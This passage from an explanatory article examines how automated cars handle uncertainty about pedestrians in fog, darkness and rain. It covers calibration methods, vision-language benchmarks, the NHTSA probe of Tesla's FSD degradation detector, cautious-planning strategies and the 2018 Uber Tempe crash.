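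Adding a little fog to the recordings barely helps. If 5% of the recordings and 5% of the driving are foggy, the circles grow slightly and again cover the guaranteed 90% of pedestrians overall. But they cover about 92% in clear weather and only 47% in fog, when coverage matters most.

Engineers could calibrate separately for fog, but they would need enough foggy recordings, and the car would have to select the right set of circles. A single "fog" category might also be too broad, because circles that are large enough at 200 metres of visibility could be too small at 50 metres.

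The car can also adjust the circles during the trip. Two seconds after each prediction, it checks whether the person ended up inside the circle, and it enlarges later circles if too many people ended up outside. This needs no advance knowledge of the weather, but it responds only after some predictions have failed. The check also relies on the same degraded sensors as the predictions. Zhang's campus shuttle partly avoids that problem by measuring its errors on mapped signs and poles.

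None of these methods protects a pedestrian whom the detector has missed, because the car has no predicted position to draw a circle around.

### Can vision-language models judge what the sensors detect?

A vision-language model, like the one in Waymo's system, might assess the whole scene, including how much of it the fog or snow hides. *ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with more than 13,000 multiple-choice questions about K-Radar's recordings of real weather. The models received a camera image and overhead pictures of the lidar and radar data.

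Some questions asked how well a given sensor could detect an object, which sensor detected it best, or whether the sensors agreed. Others asked the model to choose a cautious response, find the main danger or judge whether a path was safe. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

| Model | What the sensors detect | Cautious action | Main danger | Safe path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
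| GPT-5 | 42 | 92 | 53 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 100 | 68 | 72 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 41 | 100 | 60 | 79 |
| ReCogDrive (driving model) | 38 | 96 | 52 | 66 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 (driving model) | 14 | 100 | 57 | 42 |

Of the 15 existing models, 12 scored above 90% on cautious action but did much worse at judging the sensors and the paths. Yan and colleagues conclude that models recognise when to be careful without understanding what is dangerous.

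The high scores for caution may not show that a model can tell how uncertain it is. The questions reward conservative choices in poor visibility, so a model could do well by always picking the most careful option. Alpamayo chose the cautious action almost every time but gave the right answer about the sensors only 14% of the time. A car that drove this way would slow down in fog but might slow down just as much on a clear day.

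Another weakness is that three of the tested models helped write the answer key. InternVL3-38B and Qwen3-VL-32B drafted the labels for what each sensor could detect, and Gemini refined them. People then checked the questions and corrected mistakes, but whether a radar "partially" detects a cyclist is a matter of judgement. Gemini had the best sensor score of any existing model, which could reflect its part in writing the key. Even so, it matched only 54% of the labels on how well a single sensor detected an object. Refining those labels was easier than taking the test, because Gemini also had boxes marking where the objects were.

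Bad weather didn't consistently lower the scores. In the results Yan and colleagues published, only three of ten existing models judged individual sensors best in normal weather, not counting one model whose weather results duplicate another's. Their paper says that most models did. GPT-5 scored 40% in normal weather and 54% in sleet, and ReCogDrive did better in all four kinds of bad weather than in normal weather. The questions may have been easier in some conditions. For example, an object that snow hides completely could be easier to label than one partly visible on a clear day.

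A training experiment in the same study gives better evidence about changes in weather. Yan and colleagues trained a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on questions from normal weather and then from bad weather. The table shows how often the model correctly judged what a single sensor could detect.

| Training | Normal | Rain | Fog | Sleet | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None for this task | 42% | 39% | 35% | 42% | 44% |
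| Normal weather | 65% | 60% | 53% | 38% | 37% |
| Normal, then bad weather | 68% | 65% | 66% | 67% | 63% |

Training in normal weather helped in rain and fog but made the model worse in sleet and snow. Testing only in normal weather would have shown a gain of 24 points and no sign of a problem. Training on bad weather removed most of the differences, but this second round also used a different training method, so the bad-weather data may not explain the whole gain.

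The trained model's score for judging paths rose from 52% to 98% after the normal-weather round alone. A jump that large may mean the model learned how the question templates produced unsafe paths. Yan and colleagues don't claim that a model that answers multiple-choice questions well will also drive well, and they didn't use these models to drive a car.

### Recognising that the cameras have degraded

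The methods so far mostly assess one prediction at a time, while degradation detection assesses the sensors. Software can look for a loss of contrast, a patch of saturated pixels or an area of the image that stays the same while the car moves. It can also check whether the car detects things that should be there, such as a sign marked on the map. Without a check like this, the car can produce an empty list of objects both when fog hides a pedestrian and when no pedestrian is there.

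A driver assistance system must also warn the driver early enough. Suppose a driver takes two seconds to look up, understand the situation and start braking. At 50 km/h, the car travels 28 metres in that time and then needs another 14 metres to stop on a dry road, or 21 metres on the wet road from the earlier example. On the dry road, the warning therefore has to come at least 3 seconds before the car would reach a pedestrian, and on the wet road at least 3.5 seconds before.

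A detector that warns earlier also gives more false alarms. Suppose the cameras are seriously degraded for one minute in every 1,000, and the detector catches 95% of those minutes but also gives a false warning in 1% of the others. In 100,000 minutes, it would give 95 correct warnings and 999 false ones. Drivers who learn that about nine in ten warnings are false may start to ignore them. But if engineers raise the threshold to avoid this, some warnings may come too late or not at all.

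### The investigation of Tesla's system

The best-documented case on public roads concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system despite its name. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation into FSD in October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) cites four crashes that happened after a Tesla using FSD entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, the car struck and killed a pedestrian.

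NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis in March 2026. According to Electrek (2026), this is the last stage before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. The upgrade document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers about 3.2 million vehicles and lists nine incidents, with one death and one injury. It also lists six more recent incidents that may be related.

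The investigation now focuses on Tesla's degradation detector, which the company introduced when it began removing radar from its cars in 2021. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the detector missed common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA hasn't formally concluded that the cars have a defect.

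Tesla began work on an updated detector on 28 June 2024, one day after reporting the fatal crash of November 2023. According to the company's analysis, the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it. It probably wouldn't have changed the other six. In March 2026, NHTSA still had no information on when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

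Tesla also said on an earnings call in April 2025 that a technique it calls "direct photon-counting" eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. Using data closer to the raw sensor signal could preserve detail that ordinary image processing discards, but it can't recover detail from pixels that have reached their maximum value.

Outsiders can't check most of Tesla's case. In December 2024, Tesla asked the regulator to withhold marked parts of its first response (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2024). A later set of answers has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

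The number of crashes is uncertain too. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. Calculating the detector's failure rate would also require knowing how many times it worked in poor visibility.

In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), including several about how well the detector works. NHTSA asked how often two versions of the detector were right and wrong, including false alarms and missed cases, and how long each step takes between the first loss of visibility and the warning to the driver. It also asked which conditions the system cannot recognise.

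NHTSA has also asked why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" warning from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024, and whether Tesla studied the effect on drivers. A quieter warning annoys people less when it is false, but a driver who is looking away is more likely to miss it. The regulator has also requested everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The document's contents aren't public, and the title alone proves little about what Tesla knew.

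NHTSA is also examining Tesla's advertising, because drivers who expect the system to cope may not be ready to take over. Among other examples, it cited posts in which Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that it "can operate in all conditions". The regulator asked whether each statement matches what the system can do.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. On 6 August, NHTSA extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September, including those on "Radar Saves Us", photon-counting and the details of each crash (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The answers about the quieter warning and the detector's error counts were still due on 12 August. By early December 2026, the case appears to have neither led to a recall nor been closed.

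The case covers only some of the conditions that make pedestrians hard to detect. NHTSA defines reduced visibility as conditions that the car cannot clear, and notes that wipers and headlights may deal with ordinary rain and darkness. But even with a clean lens and working headlights, a camera can miss a person in a dark coat on a rainy night. A detector that looks only for glare, fog or a blocked lens could then report that the camera is working properly, even though the car cannot detect the person until they are closer than its stopping distance.

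## How should the car act when it is unsure?

A car that can't tell whether someone will cross still has to choose a speed. One way is to choose the speed with the lowest expected loss, which is the sum of each outcome's severity multiplied by its probability.

Suppose that braking costs 1 unit in lost time and discomfort, a collision costs 1,000, and braking now would certainly prevent the collision. Carrying on leads to a collision with probability p, so its expected cost is 1,000p. The car should brake when p is greater than

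cost of braking / cost of collision = 1/1,000

or 0.1%. In the earlier belief-update example, blur lowered the estimated chance of crossing from 0.77 to 0.46. Both figures are hundreds of times the threshold, so the car should brake either way.

If a stop delays the car by about six seconds, a ratio of 1,000 means that a collision counts as less than two hours of delay. Any realistic weight for an injury would make the threshold even lower. If braking only halved the chance of a collision, the threshold would double, but only to 0.2%.

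The value of p might exceed such a low threshold for almost everyone near the road. Strictly, p is the chance of a collision if the car carries on, which is lower than the chance that the person crosses, because many people cross with room to spare. Crossing predictors don't estimate the chance of a collision, and such an estimate is hard to check because so few collisions would be expected. If the chance were 0.1% for each of 1,842 pedestrians, the number in the PIE dataset, there would be about two.

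### Slowing early

The car doesn't have to choose between carrying on and stopping. It can slow down a little and keep watching. If it slows from speed v to speed u at a rate a, then speeds up again at a rate b, it loses

(v − u)²/(2v) × (1/a + 1/b)

seconds compared with driving on at v. The loss grows with the square of the speed reduction, so a small reduction costs little.

Suppose a car is driving at 50 km/h on a wet street and detects someone at the kerb 60 metres ahead. The table compares three plans, using the earlier half-second delay and hard braking at 4.5 m/s², with gentle braking and speeding up both at 1.5 m/s².

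| Plan | Time lost if the person stays put | If the person steps out when the car is 20 m away |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on and react | None | The car hits them at about 31 km/h |
| Slow gently to 30 km/h | 1.5 s | The car stops about 5 m short |
| Brake hard to a stop at once | 6.2 s, plus any waiting | The car has already stopped, 32 m away |

Slowing gently also gives the car 4.2 seconds to watch the person before it must brake hard, compared with 2.3 seconds at a steady 50 km/h.

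If a full stop carries a penalty of 1 unit, slowing to 30 km/h carries 0.24, and slowing first and then stopping carries 1.08. If the extra time reveals what the person will do, slowing and watching has the lowest expected penalty whenever the chance of a collision is between about 0.024% and 90%. Predicting more accurately whether the person will cross rarely changes the car's first move, but it helps the car decide when to speed up again.

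*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) compared similar strategies in a simulation. A car approached the top of a hill at about 50 km/h, and the distance it could see ahead shrank from 50 metres to 15. In one version of the test, a stationary car was hidden beyond the top.

The first planner considered only what it could see, and it couldn't stop in time. The second had a safety filter, a separate check that overrides a dangerous plan. It drove normally for two seconds and then braked hard, whether or not a car was there. When the road was clear, it accelerated rapidly until the filter overrode it again. The third planner took the filter into account when planning, so it slowed early and never needed emergency braking. The simulation had one lane, perfect sensing and no pedestrians, so it shows that this approach can avoid emergency braking but doesn't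 measure how much safer a real car would be.

### Driving no faster than the car can see

Gentle slowing works in the example because the car detects the person from 60 metres away. If it could detect people only within 15 metres, it would have to slow down before detecting anyone.

The highest speed at which it can still stop comes from setting the stopping distance equal to the reliable detection distance D:

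D = vτ + v²/(2a)

Multiplying by 2a gives v² + 2aτv − 2aD = 0, and the positive solution is

v = −aτ + √(a²τ² + 2aD)

With a detection distance D of 15 metres, a braking deceleration a of 4.5 m/s² and a reaction time τ of 0.5 seconds, the maximum speed v is 9.6 m/s, or about 34.5 km/h. Doubling the detection distance to 30 metres raises the maximum speed to only about 52 km/h.

Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, built a safety system that runs alongside the main driving software. It uses a simple lidar method that checks for anything rising from the road surface, without identifying it. Engineers can calculate how tall an object must be for the method to detect it at a given distance, which they can't do for a neural network. The system reduces the lidar's assumed range in fog, subtracts a safety margin and caps the car's speed accordingly. It also brakes if the main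 software misses an obstacle in the car's path.

In 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's recordings, the lidar method met the detection standard for 7,402 of the 7,565 objects that posed a collision risk. Bansal and colleagues checked the other 163 by hand and concluded that the method had missed none of them. They attributed 153 of the failures to reference boxes that were larger than the objects, and 10 to the method splitting one object into several. They didn't test the method on fog recordings, and the fog chamber results described earlier suggest that fog could shorten its range for pedestrians in dark clothing more than a general visibility figure implies.

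The guarantee covers stationary objects and those moving away, but not someone who steps in from the side. Suppose a pedestrian needs T seconds to reach the car's path. If the car is less than vT away when they set off, it passes first, ignoring the car's length. The worst case is a distance of exactly vT, so the car can always stop in time only if

v ≤ 2a(T − τ)

If a pedestrian takes one second to step from the kerb into the car's path, the speed limit for stopping in time is 25 km/h on the dry road and 16 km/h on the wet one, however good the sensors are. A car that passes people at the kerb faster than this relies on a prediction that they won't step out when it is too close to stop.

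### Planning for several possible futures

*Navigating uncertainty* (Cooke, Lingam and colleagues, 2026) reviews ways to turn a range of possible outcomes into a single measure of risk. The choice of measure can change what the car does. Suppose a car has a 1% chance of hitting someone whether it passes at 50 km/h or at 20 km/h. A collision carries a penalty of 1,000 at the higher speed and 100 at the lower one, and slowing down carries a penalty of 1. The average penalty is then 10 at 50 km/h and 2 at 20 km/h, so a car that minimises the average slows down. A car that considers only the most likely outcome, which is no collision, keeps its speed to avoid the penalty for slowing.

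| Measure | Pass at 50 km/h | Pass at 20 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a collision | 1% | 1% |
| Expected cost | 10 | 2 |
| Average cost of the worst 5% of cases | 200 | 21 |
| Worst possible cost | 1,000 | 101 |

The two plans are equal under a limit on the chance of a collision. Conditional value at risk, the average over the worst cases, gives rare disasters more weight than expected cost does. Planning for the worst possible case ignores probability, and Cooke and colleagues warn that it can leave a car standing still.

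Probability limits can also seem stricter than they are. A car that passes 1,000 pedestrians a day and accepts a 0.1% risk of hitting each one could have one collision a day.

Engineers often apply a probability limit by drawing a margin around each obstacle, like the circles in conformal prediction. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bases the margin's width on the estimated error in the obstacle's position. If the typical position error is 0.5 metres in each direction, a 99% margin extends about 1.4 metres on every side. Doubling the error doubles the margin to 2.8 metres, so a person standing 1.5 metres from the car's path would now count as blocking it. As with those circles, a margin based on clear-weather errors may be too small in fog.

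A more complete approach is to model the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The planner keeps a probability for each thing it can't observe directly, such as whether a pedestrian means to wait. For each possible action, it accounts for what it might observe next, how that would change its probabilities and what it would do then. It can therefore choose to slow down to get a better look without a special rule for doing so.

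The number of possible futures grows very quickly with the number of pedestrians. If ten pedestrians could each do one of three things, there are 59,049 combinations. Practical planners therefore examine a random sample, but Nyberg and colleagues point out that sampling handles rare events poorly. An event with a probability of 0.1% is missing from about 37% of samples of 1,000 futures.

Dang used a POMDP for the simulated encounters described earlier between a car and one pedestrian. The car braked at about 3 m/s² when the pedestrian walked out, but at no more than about 0.3 m/s² in the published moments of a run in which the pedestrian stayed put. A planner should brake selectively like this, but the simulated pedestrian reasoned as the planner assumed, and real people may not.

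Contingency planning is a simpler alternative. *CoPlanner* (2025) defines it as planning one short first stretch shared by every plausible future, followed by a separate continuation for each. A car might brake gently for one second whether or not a pedestrian is about to cross, then either stop or speed up. *CogDrive* (2025) similarly plans a short emergency path that stays safe for all the behaviours it predicts.

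A branching plan works only if the car will know which branch to take by the time the branches separate. Poor visibility delays that knowledge, so the stretch the branches share has to be longer, and the car has to drive it more slowly.

Nyberg and colleagues' third planner uses contingency planning. Every 0.2 seconds, it tests possible speed changes and keeps those that pass two checks. The car must avoid a collision if everything goes as predicted, and full braking must still prevent one if a hidden vehicle behaves as dangerously as the model allows. If no option passes, the car follows the emergency plan it checked in the previous cycle. But the review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) finds that most contingency planning methods don't explicitly assess hidden areas, and that running them fast enough in dense traffic is still difficult.

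Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, sets bounds on how other people can reasonably be expected to move, without using probabilities. The car must keep enough distance to avoid a collision as long as they stay within those bounds. If the distance becomes too short, the car must make a "proper response", usually braking.

RSS is easier to check than a learned prediction, but choosing its bounds on pedestrian movement is a judgement about acceptable risk. A pedestrian 1.5 metres from the car's path who moves at up to 2 m/s could reach it in 0.75 seconds, which limits the car to 8 km/h on a wet road. A child running at 4 m/s would reach it in less than 0.4 seconds, before the car began to brake. No speed would be safe in that case, so any usable rule has to exclude some movements that pedestrians really make.

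### Allowing for people the car can't see

A planner can assume that someone might come out of a hidden area. Researchers mostly study areas behind parked cars and walls, but a planner can handle fog similarly by treating everything beyond the reliable detection distance as hidden. Nyberg and colleagues also suggest shrinking the area that the car counts as visible when its sensors are imperfect.

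*OcclusionCBF* (2026) demonstrated the idea with two small wheeled robots approaching each other around a wall. A robot that ignored the hidden area reacted too late and crashed. When the robot used a filter that accounted for a possible hidden obstacle, it steered away before detecting the other robot.

Ma, Song and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test with pedestrians, in *OnCue*. They added pedestrians to recordings of real traffic, emerging from behind other vehicles or out of hidden areas. The recorded traffic stayed fixed, but the tested car could change its speed and path. For each case, they searched up to 1,316 manoeuvres to check whether the car could still avoid the pedestrian after they became visible.

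The table covers 61 cases in which the search found no safe manoeuvre at that point, although there would have been one if the car had seen the person earlier. "Nothing hidden" means the researchers let the planner see through the obstructions. The last column gives the median distance the car covered in four seconds under each planner, with the pedestrian removed.

| Planner | Collisions, person hidden | Collisions, nothing hidden | Distance in 4 s |
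|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rules | 100% | 7.2% | 40.9 m |
| Basic rules, driving slower | 11.6% | 3.1% | 23.9 m |
| Basic rules, imagining hidden people | 23.7% | 7.2% | 17.1 m |
| PDM-Closed (compares several plans) | 83.8% | 53.5% | 41.1 m |
| LatentDriver (learned) | 73.9% | 73.9% | 45.6 m |

The car had fewer collisions and got further by driving slower than by using the more sophisticated method of imagining hidden people. In the tests with hidden vehicles, however, the sophisticated method got further than the slow planner and responded safely more often. LatentDriver did no better when nothing was hidden, probably because its input covers a limited area that can leave out a visible person.

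The slow planner's 11.6% collision rate makes it look safer than it was. Pedestrians who were already walking kept to a fixed timetable, so a slow car could arrive too late to encounter them. Ma and colleagues counted a success only if the car met the pedestrian on time and avoided them without causing another problem. The slow planner succeeded in 6.1% of cases, so in about 82% it neither hit the pedestrian nor succeeded.

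Many other crashes were avoidable even after the hidden road user appeared. In 484 tests with pedestrians, cyclists or vehicles, the search found a safe manoeuvre at that point. When the researchers delayed the response by half a second, the search still found one in 78% of these tests.

Ma and colleagues then trained LatentDriver on the safe manoeuvres. It collided in 23.7% of those 484 tests, compared with 78.4% for a version trained only on ordinary driving. But with nobody in the way, it covered 58 metres in eight seconds instead of 71, and it hit other road users in 4.6% of tests instead of 0.4%. In tests where it drove at least as far as the other version, this training still cut collisions from 77% to 42%, so slower driving doesn't explain the whole gain.

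Researchers can require a minimum level of progress to guard against a planner that becomes safe just by driving very slowly. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) measures whether a car slows before a hidden pedestrian appears. When choosing between trained versions, the paper rejects any that makes less than 90% of the original's progress in matching scenes.

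A planner can also underestimate the risk of its own plans. In 228 simulated drives, the system in *SAFER* (2026) had 68 collisions while moving, 20 of them with pedestrians. Before these crashes, it gave its plans much lower risk scores than a similar risk estimator gave to recorded collisions. One likely reason is that a planner that chooses the path with the lowest predicted risk from many options tends to choose paths whose risk it has underestimated.

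### Which doubts are worth resolving?

A car has limited time and computing power, so it can't investigate every uncertainty. Chen and colleagues argued in October 2026 that it should use extra computation only on uncertainties that could change its plan.

The SIGMA system can query a larger AI model on a remote server. Before doing so, it generates several versions of the scene that fit the sensor data and plans a path through each. If the paths are nearly the same, a clearer picture wouldn't help. If some are much better than the cautious plan the car would otherwise follow, SIGMA compares the average improvement with the cost and delay of a query.

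In the pedestrian example, refining the estimate from 0.46 to 0.77 has no value because the car slows down either way. Finding out for certain that the person is waiting for a bus would help, because the car could then carry on.

In a simulated street with traffic cones, a barrier and a bin, SIGMA asked for help twice and finished in 22.4 seconds, while a system that asked every five seconds made four requests and took 24.1 seconds. At a junction with an unfamiliar moving vehicle, SIGMA took 17.3 seconds instead of 23.4 because it asked for help when overtaking was possible. In other tests with two unknown objects, it raised the success rate by more than 6%.

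None of these tests included pedestrians. The method only varies the positions of objects the car has already detected, so it can't account for the value of searching for a person whom every sensor has missed. It also measures how much the car could improve on a cautious plan, so a more dangerous version of the scene counts against asking, even though a warning might be more useful than a less cautious plan.

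### What caution costs

Unnecessary caution delays a car only slightly in one encounter, but the delays add up over a trip. A car that passes 100 people near the kerb loses about 10 minutes if it stops for each of them, or about two and a half minutes if it slows to 30 km/h each time.

"Phantom braking" means braking for a hazard that isn't there, such as a plume of spray. It can cause a rear-end crash. Suppose another driver follows one second behind at 50 km/h and takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the automated car brakes at 4.5 m/s² and the driver then brakes equally hard, the driver hits it while going about 24 km/h faster. If the automated car slows gently to 30 km/h and the driver does the same after 1.5 seconds, the gap shrinks from 13.9 metres to 5.6 and the cars don't collide.

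The risk of a rear-end crash strengthens the case against hard braking, but usually not enough to justify carrying on. If one hard stop in 100 caused a rear-end crash with 200 units of harm, the average harm from a stop would rise from 1 unit to 3, and the threshold for braking from 0.1% to 0.3%. Cooke and colleagues also raise the issue of fairness, because a strategy that protects the car's passengers may shift risk onto pedestrians and cyclists.

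A planner that avoids uncertainty can also steer badly. Ryu and colleagues had to train their planner to follow the lane because it could otherwise drift towards areas with less uncertainty. Too much caution can leave the car with no path. In Chen and colleagues' junction test, a version without remote help failed every time because the margins around two unknown objects left too little room to turn. On a narrow street, a car stuck like this could hold up buses and ambulances.

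Pedestrians may also learn that the car always yields, which lets them win the yielding game described earlier every time. Suppose people arrive at random at an average rate of λ per second, and the car needs a gap of G seconds to get through. If everyone crosses immediately, its average wait is

(e^(λG) − λG − 1)/λ

If the car needs a five-second gap and one person arrives every five seconds, it waits 3.6 seconds on average. The average wait rises to 17 seconds with one person every two seconds, and to more than two minutes with one every second. A car that always yields may therefore work well on a quiet street but be almost useless outside a busy station.

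The car shouldn't threaten not to stop, but it can creep forward slowly enough to stop for anyone who steps out. This shows pedestrians that the car is trying to move, and some will wait. Creeping won't clear a steady stream of people, so a different route may be better.

### Slowing, stopping and getting help

When conditions get worse, the simplest fallback is to slow down to match the detection distance, but this takes time. If a car at 50 km/h enters a fog bank that cuts its detection distance from 60 metres to 15, it needs about 1.5 seconds and 18 metres of hard braking to slow to 34.5 km/h. Gentle braking takes 3.4 seconds and 41 metres. Until it reaches that speed, the car cannot stop in time for someone who appears at the edge of its view. Slowing before the fog, using weather reports or warnings from other cars, avoids both this danger and the hard braking.

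Remote staff can help with questions that don't need an immediate answer, such as whether the car may pass a blocked lane. They are too slow to help when a pedestrian steps off the kerb. If a staff member needs five seconds to understand the scene and reply, a car at 30 km/h travels 42 metres in that time, so it has to slow down or stop before asking. Remote staff also depend on the car's sensors and can't see a pedestrian if fog hides them from every camera.

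The car must also stay safe if the connection fails. In SIGMA, the car follows advice from a remote model only if it arrives before a deadline and passes an onboard check. Otherwise, the car keeps to its own plan. The same safeguards would suit human helpers.

If the weather moves outside the operational design domain, a driverless car has to end the trip safely or reach a road where it can still operate. SAE International calls the stable, stopped state at the end of a fallback a "minimal risk condition". Some risk remains because a stopped car can itself be a hazard.

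Suppose fog limits visibility to 50 metres and an automated car stops in its lane. A driver approaching at 50 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs about 42 metres to stop on a wet road, so they would narrowly avoid the car. At 80 km/h, the driver needs 88 metres and would hit it at about 67 km/h. On the faster road, it may be safer for the automated car to continue slowly with its hazard lights on until it reaches a lay-by or side street, although a slow car in fog could also be hit from behind.

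Stopping can be dangerous in clear air too, for example on a railway crossing, in a tunnel or just beyond a blind bend. The planner therefore needs to keep a suitable stopping place within reach throughout the trip, and to send the car there while the sensors can still guide it. Some fast roads may have no such place for several kilometres. An operator can avoid the problem by keeping its cars off those roads when fog is forecast, or by suspending the service.

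## What does the record on public roads show?

The best-documented collision between an automated car and a pedestrian happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. An Uber test car, a modified Volvo with a safety driver at the wheel, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a dry, street-lit road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the last few seconds before impact in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

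| Seconds before impact | Speed | Software's label for her | Software's prediction and the car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 km/h | Vehicle (from radar) | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 72 km/h | Unknown object (from lidar) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 km/h | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between the two predictions above |
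| 2.6 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 70 km/h | Unknown object | Standing partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 70 km/h | Bicycle | In the car's lane; collision imminent |
| 0.2 | 65 km/h | Bicycle | An alarm sounds and the car plans to slow gently |
| 0.02 | 63 km/h | – | The safety driver takes the wheel |

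Each time the software changed its label for the woman, it discarded the record of where she had been and treated her as a new object with no known movement. When it labelled her a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane for long enough to calculate her speed, it predicted that she would continue along that lane.

Uber's software never labelled her a pedestrian. Even that label might not have helped at once, because the software's list of possible goals for a pedestrian didn't include crossing away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from the person's movement, after it had continuously labelled them a pedestrian.

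### Why the car didn't brake

Uber had limited the car's automatic braking to 7 m/s² and the rate at which braking could build up to 5 m/s³. With these limits, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach full strength, and a car travelling at 72 km/h needs about 42 metres to stop. To stop in time, the car had to start braking at least 2.1 seconds before reaching the pedestrian, but the software didn't identify the danger until 1.2 seconds before impact.

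When an emergency called for harder braking than the limits in Uber's software allowed, the software held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the safety driver took over. Uber told the NTSB that it used this delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. The software didn't warn the driver when the delay began. After the delay, the car braked as hard as its limits allowed if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gently.

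Braking at 7 m/s² from the moment the software detected the danger would have cut the impact speed from 63 km/h to about 28 km/h, ignoring the time braking force takes to build up.

The safety driver was looking down from about six seconds before impact until one second before. She had put her phone, which was streaming a television show, at the bottom of the centre console, and had spent about a third of the driving time looking in that direction. Months earlier, Uber had cut the staff in each test car from two people to one. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor.

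Uber's software also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking system on and 20 variations in how the woman walked. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

### How much did darkness matter?

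The radar detected the woman in the dark when the car was about 107 metres away. A car travelling at 72 km/h that brakes at 7 m/s² after a half-second delay needs about 39 metres to stop. That left about 3.4 seconds to observe her before deciding to brake, which is longer than most crossing predictors need.

A system that used only the camera might have had almost no time to react. In the forward camera's recording, the woman becomes visible about two seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 38 metres away. But a recording can make a street look darker than it is. When police repeated the scene under the same lighting, an officer driving the car could see a colleague in similar dark clothes from 194 metres away. That officer was driving at only 8 km/h and knew what to look for, so an ordinary driver might not have noticed the woman until the car was closer.

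Her intentions weren't especially unclear either. She was already crossing the road, and a straight-line projection of her path would probably have put her in front of the car. She looked towards the car only about a second before impact, so a predictor that relied on a glance at traffic would have been too late.

The Tempe crash is therefore a poor example of bad visibility and unclear intent making each other worse. The car had enough time to track the pedestrian, but its software repeatedly discarded what it had recorded. Darkness may have made her harder to classify, but NTSB didn't measure how much.

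### What has changed since

Before Uber resumed road tests in December 2018, it changed the software to keep an object's history when the object's label changes and to allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It also removed the one-second pause, allowed hard braking even when a collision is unavoidable, and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. Each car again carried two staff, and Uber monitored their attention in real time. It limited testing to 40 km/h on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh.

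In Uber's simulation of the crash, a later version of the software recognised the woman as a pedestrian from 88 metres away and braked in time. The engineers who worked on that version already knew about the crash, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would respond to other unexpected pedestrians.

Companies now carry passengers without a safety driver, which removes the risk of an inattentive driver but also removes a backup. A 2021 NHTSA order requires companies to report crashes involving automated cars, which gives researchers much more data.

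### Crashes at dawn, at dusk and in rain

Automated cars are about five times as likely as human drivers to crash at dawn or dusk, according to a widely reported finding in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024). Abdel-Aty and Ding matched each of 548 crashes of automated cars in California with five crashes of human-driven cars that happened at the same or a similar location, on the same kind of road and at similar times.

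| Condition | Odds ratio, automated against human | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dawn or dusk | 5.25 | 2.55 to 10.79 |
| Turning | 1.99 | 1.42 to 2.78 |
| Rain | 0.34 | 0.20 to 0.58 |

Darkness was not among the 11 factors that the model found significant.

Every case in the study is a crash, so these ratios don't compare crash rates. The 5.25 means that a crash at dawn or dusk had higher odds of involving an automated car than a comparable crash at another time. That could be because automated cars cope badly with changing light, as Abdel-Aty and Ding suggest, or because they do a larger share of their driving at those hours than human drivers do. If automated cars did 10% of their driving at dawn and dusk and human drivers did 5%, the ratio would be about 2.1 even if both were equally safe in every kind of light.

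The encouraging result for rain has the same problem. If automated cars did 2% of their driving in rain, human drivers did 5%, and both were equally safe, the ratio would be about 0.39, close to the reported 0.34. Abdel-Aty and Ding credit radar and other sensors, but companies that kept their test cars off the road in the rain would get a similar result. Abdel-Aty and Ding acknowledge that a direct comparison is "not viable" because the amount of driving differs so much.

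The dawn and dusk result also rests on very few crashes. According to the study's supplement, about 2.6% of the 548 crashes, or roughly 14, happened in that light, compared with 4.9% of all the human-driven crashes. Matching by time of day should also make the light similar within each group, so the ratio depends heavily on the few groups in which the light differed.

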